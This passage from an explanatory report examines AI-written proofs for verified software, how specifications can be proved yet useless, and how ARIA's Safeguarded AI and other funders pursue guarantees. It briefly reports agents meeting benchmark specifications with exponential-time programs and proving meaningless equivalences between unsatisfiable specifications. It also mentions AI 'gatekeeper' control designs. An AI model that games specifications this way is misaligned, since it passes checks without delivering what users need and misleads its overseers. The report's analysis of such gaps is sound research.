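The work exposed 11 faults in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It is too early to know how many faults the proof missed, because the first version of the paper appeared in September 2026. By comparison, seL4 has been tested and used for more than 15 years.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof that one compiler pass preserves the meaning of programs. A language model wrote the proof in about 96 hours of assisted work, while experts took several months on a comparable pass. But the experts had to invent their proof technique while the model followed a known one, and nobody recorded how long people spent supervising the model. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compares an agent's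 proofs with human proofs written from the same specifications. On 813 shared lemmas, the median proof was 12 lines long for the agent and 17 for humans, but the agent's proofs were harder to read.

Verification can still require considerable computing resources. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of a widely used decompression library and aims only to show that they never misuse memory. Checking a single file could take hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory.

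### A proved but useless specification

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model writes this specification:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

The following program meets it:

```
return []
```

The proof takes one line. An empty list has no elements, so no two can be in the wrong order. The checker correctly accepts the proof, and the guarantee holds for every input and for as long as the program runs.

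A program sorts a list of numbers if its output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, the program could return a list of zeros, even if the specification also required the output to be as long as the input. The second condition is not enough by itself either, because a program that returns its input unchanged would meet it.

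These specifications still set no limit on running time. A program could meet them by trying every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. *P³* reports that agents sometimes satisfy benchmark specifications with exponential-time programs of this kind.

Experts can overlook such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

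### Testing a specification

Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can be read in two ways, and no proof can determine which one the user wanted. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4.

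The user can supply examples, though, and Lahiri explains how to test a specification against them before anyone has written the program. A specification is sound on a set of examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. A tool can generate the wrong outputs by altering the correct ones.

For the input 3, 1, 2, the sorting program's correct output is 1, 2, 3. The specification "the output is in order" accepts this output, so it is sound on the example. Of the three altered outputs (1, 2), (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3), it rejects only the last, so its completeness is one third. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, it rejects all three.

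The result depends on the examples and on whether the altered outputs resemble real program mistakes. A specification can also include conditions that a computer can't check just by running them, such as a statement about all whole numbers, and these require more elaborate tools.

Users can also review a specification through examples, without reading any logic. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. It might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

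The CLEVER audit suggests also testing a specification by having someone write a second one independently and trying to prove the two equivalent. Such comparisons exposed most of the wrong reference specifications, because a failed proof showed where the two specifications disagreed. But under CLEVER's definition, any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent, and one agent proved two such meaningless equivalences.

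The comparison is also weaker if similar models write both specifications. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that a mistake escapes a second check. Let b be the chance that the first model misreads a request and t the chance that the second would miss the mistake, where both vary from one request to another. Then

P(mistake escapes) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance between the two models' error rates is positive if both models have trouble with the same requests. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs similarly failed on the same inputs. When the covariance is positive, more mistakes go undetected than one would predict from the two average error rates. Ghanem argues that people should therefore make the final decision about what the specification requires.

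### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) claims to predict how many rounds a model and a verifier need. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and having a solver check the result. In each round, the current stage succeeds with probability δ. If it fails, the model tries the same stage again.

1. A stage takes exactly k rounds with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻¹δ.
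2. The average of this distribution is 1/δ rounds.
3. The four stages together therefore take 4/δ rounds on average.

With δ = 0.5, the average is eight rounds. The derivation is correct, and the result remains an upper limit if the chance of success varies, provided that chance is at least δ at every stage regardless of what happened before.

Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials agreed with the formula. In these trials, a program drew random numbers from the distribution in step 1 and added them up. The trials used no language model or verifier, so they could confirm only the arithmetic.

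The paper also offers a formula for setting time limits, but the formula is wrong even under the paper's own assumptions. It limits the probability of needing more than k rounds to a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which comes to at most 0.8% for δ = 0.5 and ten rounds. The correct probability is 176/1024, or 17%, because the work is unfinished whenever fewer than four of the ten rounds succeed.

The main difficulty is finding a value for δ. Dantas and colleagues take typical values from published success rates, such as the 47.9% of theorems that the Baldur system proved at its first attempt. That figure is the share of theorems proved, not the chance of success on each one. A system that always proved the easier 48% and never proved the others would have the same success rate. The formula would predict about eight rounds for that system, but on more than half of the theorems the loop would never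 end.

The chance of success is zero if the statement is false, as with CLEVER's impossible specifications. Some true statements also have no proof in a given system, and no general test can identify all unprovable statements in advance. An agent should therefore look for a refutation as well as a proof, as *WybeCoder* (2026) allowed its agents to do on VERINA.

The chance of success may also fall after repeated failures, for example if the model keeps trying the same wrong idea. A failure at a late stage may also force the model to rewrite the code. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the model would need four successes in a row, which takes 30 rounds on average when δ is 0.5.

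Even where the bound holds, it predicts only how soon the checker will accept a proof. The checker would probably accept one in the first round for the sorting program that returns an empty list.

### What cheaper proof can and can't change

Using AI to write proofs removes much of the labour of verifying a program for the first time, and the British research agency ARIA is counting on this. It may help even more with keeping a program verified as it changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) repeats an old objection that a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original, and the long effort to verify seL4 again after one small change shows why people worried. If an agent can redo a proof in minutes or days, developers can produce one for every version. Even a program that changes every night could then have a new proof each morning, provided the specification still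 fits.

When a change should only make a program faster, the old version can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote functions and proved that each new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. They produced verified improvements for 156 of 189 VERINA programs, with a median speedup of about 12% over the whole set. Such a proof also guarantees that the new version keeps every wrong output of the old one.

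Most updates are meant to change what a program does, so somebody has to change the specification too. Lahiri lists this among the field's open problems. A request such as "add caching" describes what is new but not what must stay the same, and a proof guarantees only the behaviour that the specification includes.

Making proofs easier to write also doesn't make the model of the world any less uncertain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official model of the RISC-V processor and had to fix it before they could rely on the model. Their theorem still assumes particular rules for the order in which one processor core's changes to memory become visible to the others, so it doesn't cover chips that follow looser rules. Even with unlimited time to write proofs, an agent couldn't learn from them that a vehicle's brakes had worn out.

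Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the specification or the assumptions contain a mistake that could cause a serious failure. Even a perfect proof then can't raise the probability that the system is free of such mistakes above 95%. To raise it further, people have to test the specification against what users want and measure the machine and its surroundings.

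## What research funders pay for and what the theory can deliver

The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its original aim was to obtain mathematical guarantees for powerful AI working in the physical world. Its next demonstrations will instead be security software, a field with working examples since the seL4 proof of 2009.

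### ARIA's original plan

David Dalrymple designed the programme around the ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal on which he was first author. An AI system would act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the system's outputs against a model of the world and a safety specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the aim in 2024 was to show that leading AI systems could do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

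The work had three areas. The first was languages and software tools for describing systems and checking certificates. In the second, a machine-learning team would develop AI to help experts build mathematical models and to train controllers that a tool can verify. ARIA planned a single £18 million grant for this work. The third area covered applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £5.4 million for its first phase, which would collect requirements, data and benchmarks.

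One example Ammann gives of a specification the tools should handle is an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. An AI system that balances an electricity grid, for instance, might be allowed to add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a blackout. Engineers can use a supermartingale to prove such a bound for a small controller within a model of the grid. But the real risk also includes the chance that the model is wrong about demand, weather or equipment, and engineers would have to show that this chance is well below one in 10,000 too.

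ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates and one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. The projects are meant to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Seven are listed as closed, which could mean that they failed or simply finished. ARIA offered another £14.2 million to between three and six teams to turn the theory into software that people and AI agents can use, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*.

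### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it would no longer choose a machine-learning team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably reject all the applicants, because AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

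Later results, such as the xv6 proof, support this forecast for writing proofs, but less so for modelling and specification, which still depended largely on people.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in the physical world and gave its reason on the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It had hypothesised that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. It concluded that the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis. If dangerous models are openly available, a gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use one.

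Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the May 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She plans to extend the methods later to hardware, energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, she suggests verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model can still predict the wrong number of infections.

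The first-phase projects on physical applications will run to their planned end. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Any guarantee about a supply chain would need groundwork like this, which a better proof-writing agent can't do by itself.

### The 2026 call for verified security software

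ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) is a £20 million call for proposals published on 20 May 2026. ARIA plans to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent "red team" £2–3 million to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target.

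ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people, who will work for at most 15 months. That is at most five person-years, a quarter of what the original seL4 proof took. Each team may also spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Seven cycles at that limit would cost £1.4 million, nearly half of a typical grant, so ARIA is relying on machines to do much of the work.

One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may connect over WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between devices over the internet. A blue team would verify this software against the specification that a device can find and reach only the devices that the access policy permits. The proof must show that registering a device, changing its keys and removing it all preserve this condition. Since the condition is an invariant, the guarantee would last as long as its assumptions held. One assumption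 is that the service that issues identities makes no mistakes. If an impostor obtained a genuine identity, the software would let the impostor in and still meet its specification.

ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which send data over a network or a bus to exploit the behaviour of code. This excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. The guarantee would therefore not cover the misconfigured tests that let AI models break into three organisations in 2026. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

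The red team's attacks mainly test the specification and the assumptions, since a checker has already accepted the proof. ARIA's red team has one week, compared with six for the attackers in DARPA's HACMS programme, although it can watch the component being built and use AI. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a week without a successful attack would give only a 50% chance of a second such week, even if attacks came at a steady rate.

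ARIA requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can search them for gaps. It will also judge how precise each specification is, how realistically it describes the attackers, and whether anyone is likely to use the component.

ARIA had planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. When it reopened the call to further blue teams, it had still not named the successful applicants and expected to do so "in the coming months". The next deadline was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA can't show how much its funding has achieved until the teams have completed some cycles.

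### What other funders want guaranteed

DARPA took less of a risk with HACMS. Fisher and colleagues explain that the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler were crucial to its decision to fund the programme, so DARPA was paying to apply a theory that had already worked. Its goal was also narrow. It wanted vehicle software without the programming errors that remote attackers exploit, assuming correct hardware and no physical access to the vehicle. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

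DARPA's more ambitious Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, sought continual assurance for machines with learned components, both during design and in operation. Certified small networks and run-time monitors now provide part of that assurance. A later programme, PROVERS, returned to conventional software. It is meant to let developers who are not proof experts produce proofs and maintain them as code changes. The theory for this exists, and the remaining problem is mostly labour.

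In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered up to $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Applicants had to state precise safety guarantees for a whole system and support them with rigorous evidence. The foundation accepted that verifying a learned component on all possible inputs might be impossible, and suggested establishing guarantees on data from realistic but pessimistic conditions instead. Such a guarantee resembles the failure bounds that Vin and colleagues obtained for a simulated car and drone. Its value depends on how well the test conditions match those the system meets in use.

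ARIA has a second programme, Scaling Trust, with nearly £50 million. Innovate UK Business Connect describes the programme's research goal as moving from empirical to "theory-driven guarantees" for AI agents that negotiate and work with one another. Existing methods can verify the protocols that carry the agents' messages, but can't yet show that an agent built on a language model will negotiate a sensible agreement.

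Company and philanthropic money also goes to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 announcement from the government department DSIT, reports more than £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund aims for advanced AI to act as people intend, which is a much broader goal than verification. Nobody has a specification of that goal that could be used in a proof.

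The table compares what each programme seeks with the closest kind of guarantee that researchers can now give, whoever paid for the research.

| Programme | What it seeks | Closest guarantee available |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Vehicle software that resists remote attack | Proved software components |
| PROVERS | Proofs that ordinary developers can maintain | Proved components, with automatic repair after some changes |
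| Safeguarded AI, 2026 call | Security software with machine-checked proofs | Proved software components |
| Assured Autonomy | Continual assurance of machines that learn | Certified small networks and run-time monitors |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Precise safety guarantees for whole learning systems | Certified small networks and bounded failure rates in simulation |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 aim | Quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical work | Bounded failure rates for small controllers within a model; none yet for general-purpose AI |
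| Scaling Trust | Theory-based guarantees for cooperating agents | Proved protocols; none yet for the agents' decisions |
| Alignment Project | Advanced AI that acts as people intend | None yet |

The programmes' budgets are a poor measure of global spending on verification. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so some of the money may be counted twice. Announced sums can also differ from the amounts spent, as with ARIA's £18 million. AI companies seldom publish how much of their research budgets they spend on proofs. HACMS could draw on years of earlier work on seL4 and CompCert, so its budget alone would understate the cost of its results.

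### Verification in published research agendas

In their 2015 paper *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divide research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. They use "verification" to mean showing that a system was built right, and "validity" to mean showing that it was the right system to build. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list can be verified if its specification requires only that the output be in order, but it still fails on validity.

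They also identified the difficulty that ARIA later faced. Conventional software runs on a machine that its designers can describe exactly, while a robot works in surroundings that its designers only partly know. They suggested verifying that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the real environment. A system verified this way could still hit a pedestrian it had not detected, as in the collision that Zheng and colleagues describe.

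The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 researchers and officials helped prepare in 2025, covers three main areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. Verification falls in the second area, after specification and design. This order fits the evidence about AI-written proofs, since an agent can now prove many programs correct once somebody has decided what they should do. The Consensus lists worthwhile problems but does not promise that they have solutions.

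### Arguments for paying before the theory is ready

ARIA's main argument is that costs are falling because AI can now do most of the search for proofs. But the tools around the proof checkers were designed for people working on a few files at a time. Ammann wants a shared database that lets many agents work in parallel on their own copies and stores a theorem only with a valid proof. Building it takes years, so if funders wait until agents can verify whole systems, the agents may have nowhere suitable to do it. The tools are a reasonable use of public money because they will be open source by default, so a company that paid for them would also be helping its competitors.

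Cyber defence is also urgent. ARIA points out that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models discovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install each repair, often on old systems that can't easily be shut down. A proof can rule out a whole class of faults before anyone attacks.

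ARIA values a robust solution to pure cyberattacks at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide. If that is right, £59 million would be well spent even with only a one-in-17,000 chance of bringing such a solution forward by a year. However, a few verified components are far from a robust worldwide solution. The same arithmetic would also justify almost any research on the problem, so it can't establish that proof is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

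OpenAI, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, makes a more general argument for funding theory early. It argues that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, so somebody should support research that would still matter if they did. This argument favours spreading money over several approaches. ARIA's 22 theory projects fit it better than ARIA's security call, which concentrates on methods that already work.

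### Arguments for spending the money elsewhere

AI systems can already find and repair many faults cheaply. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams' AI systems searched real code for faults that the organisers had planted. The systems found 86% of the faults and repaired 68% of those they found, or about 58% of the total. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. CyberScoop reports prizes totalling $8.5 million for the three winning teams, and Axios reports an average cost of $152 per task. At that cost, the smallest blue-team grant would pay for about 20,000 tasks.

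The British government has used AI in a similar way. Two pilots helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This protects software that people depend on now. Proof is much less suited to old code. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify it because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. But the AI systems in DARPA's contest left more than 40% of the planted faults unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. A sensible defender would therefore patch the old code and put a small verified component in front of it, which ARIA's call also encourages.

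Specifications are a more serious obstacle. Ammann acknowledges that they remain hard to get right for real systems, and more spending on proof search will not change that. ARIA funds some work on this problem. One group of projects is developing ways for people to inspect specifications and notice hidden assumptions. Another studies how the people affected by a system could agree on which risks are acceptable.

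ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant because it expected AI companies to soon build agents that are good at writing proofs. If that forecast is right, public money for proof-writing mostly makes such agents available sooner. Companies have less incentive to measure how often a world model is wrong, or to write open specifications for water systems and medical devices, so a funder who accepts the forecast could reasonably put a larger share into specifications and measurements.

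Successful research doesn't guarantee use. HACMS ended in 2017, and Ammann admits that formal methods are still a specialist's tool. Fisher and colleagues partly blame incentives. They say software companies pay for verification while others get the benefits, because society has rarely held companies responsible for flaws in their code. They hoped that military buyers would begin to require proofs. Liability laws and purchasing rules might therefore do more to increase the use of verified software than another research grant, although a government can hardly require proofs that no supplier can yet afford to produce.

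This funding is small compared with other public spending on AI safety and security. In October 2026 the British government announced £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. It also allocated £130 million to AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Each of these sums exceeds the Safeguarded AI programme's entire budget, so cancelling the programme would free little money for testing, monitoring or biosecurity.

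The choice of targets within the programme probably matters more. SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, is another of ARIA's suggested targets. One fault in a widely used SSH program can expose millions of machines, and published standards already describe the protocol. Translating those standards into a formal specification is difficult, but the team knows what it has to translate. An agent that answers a company's email has no such standard, and spending more on proofs can't create one.
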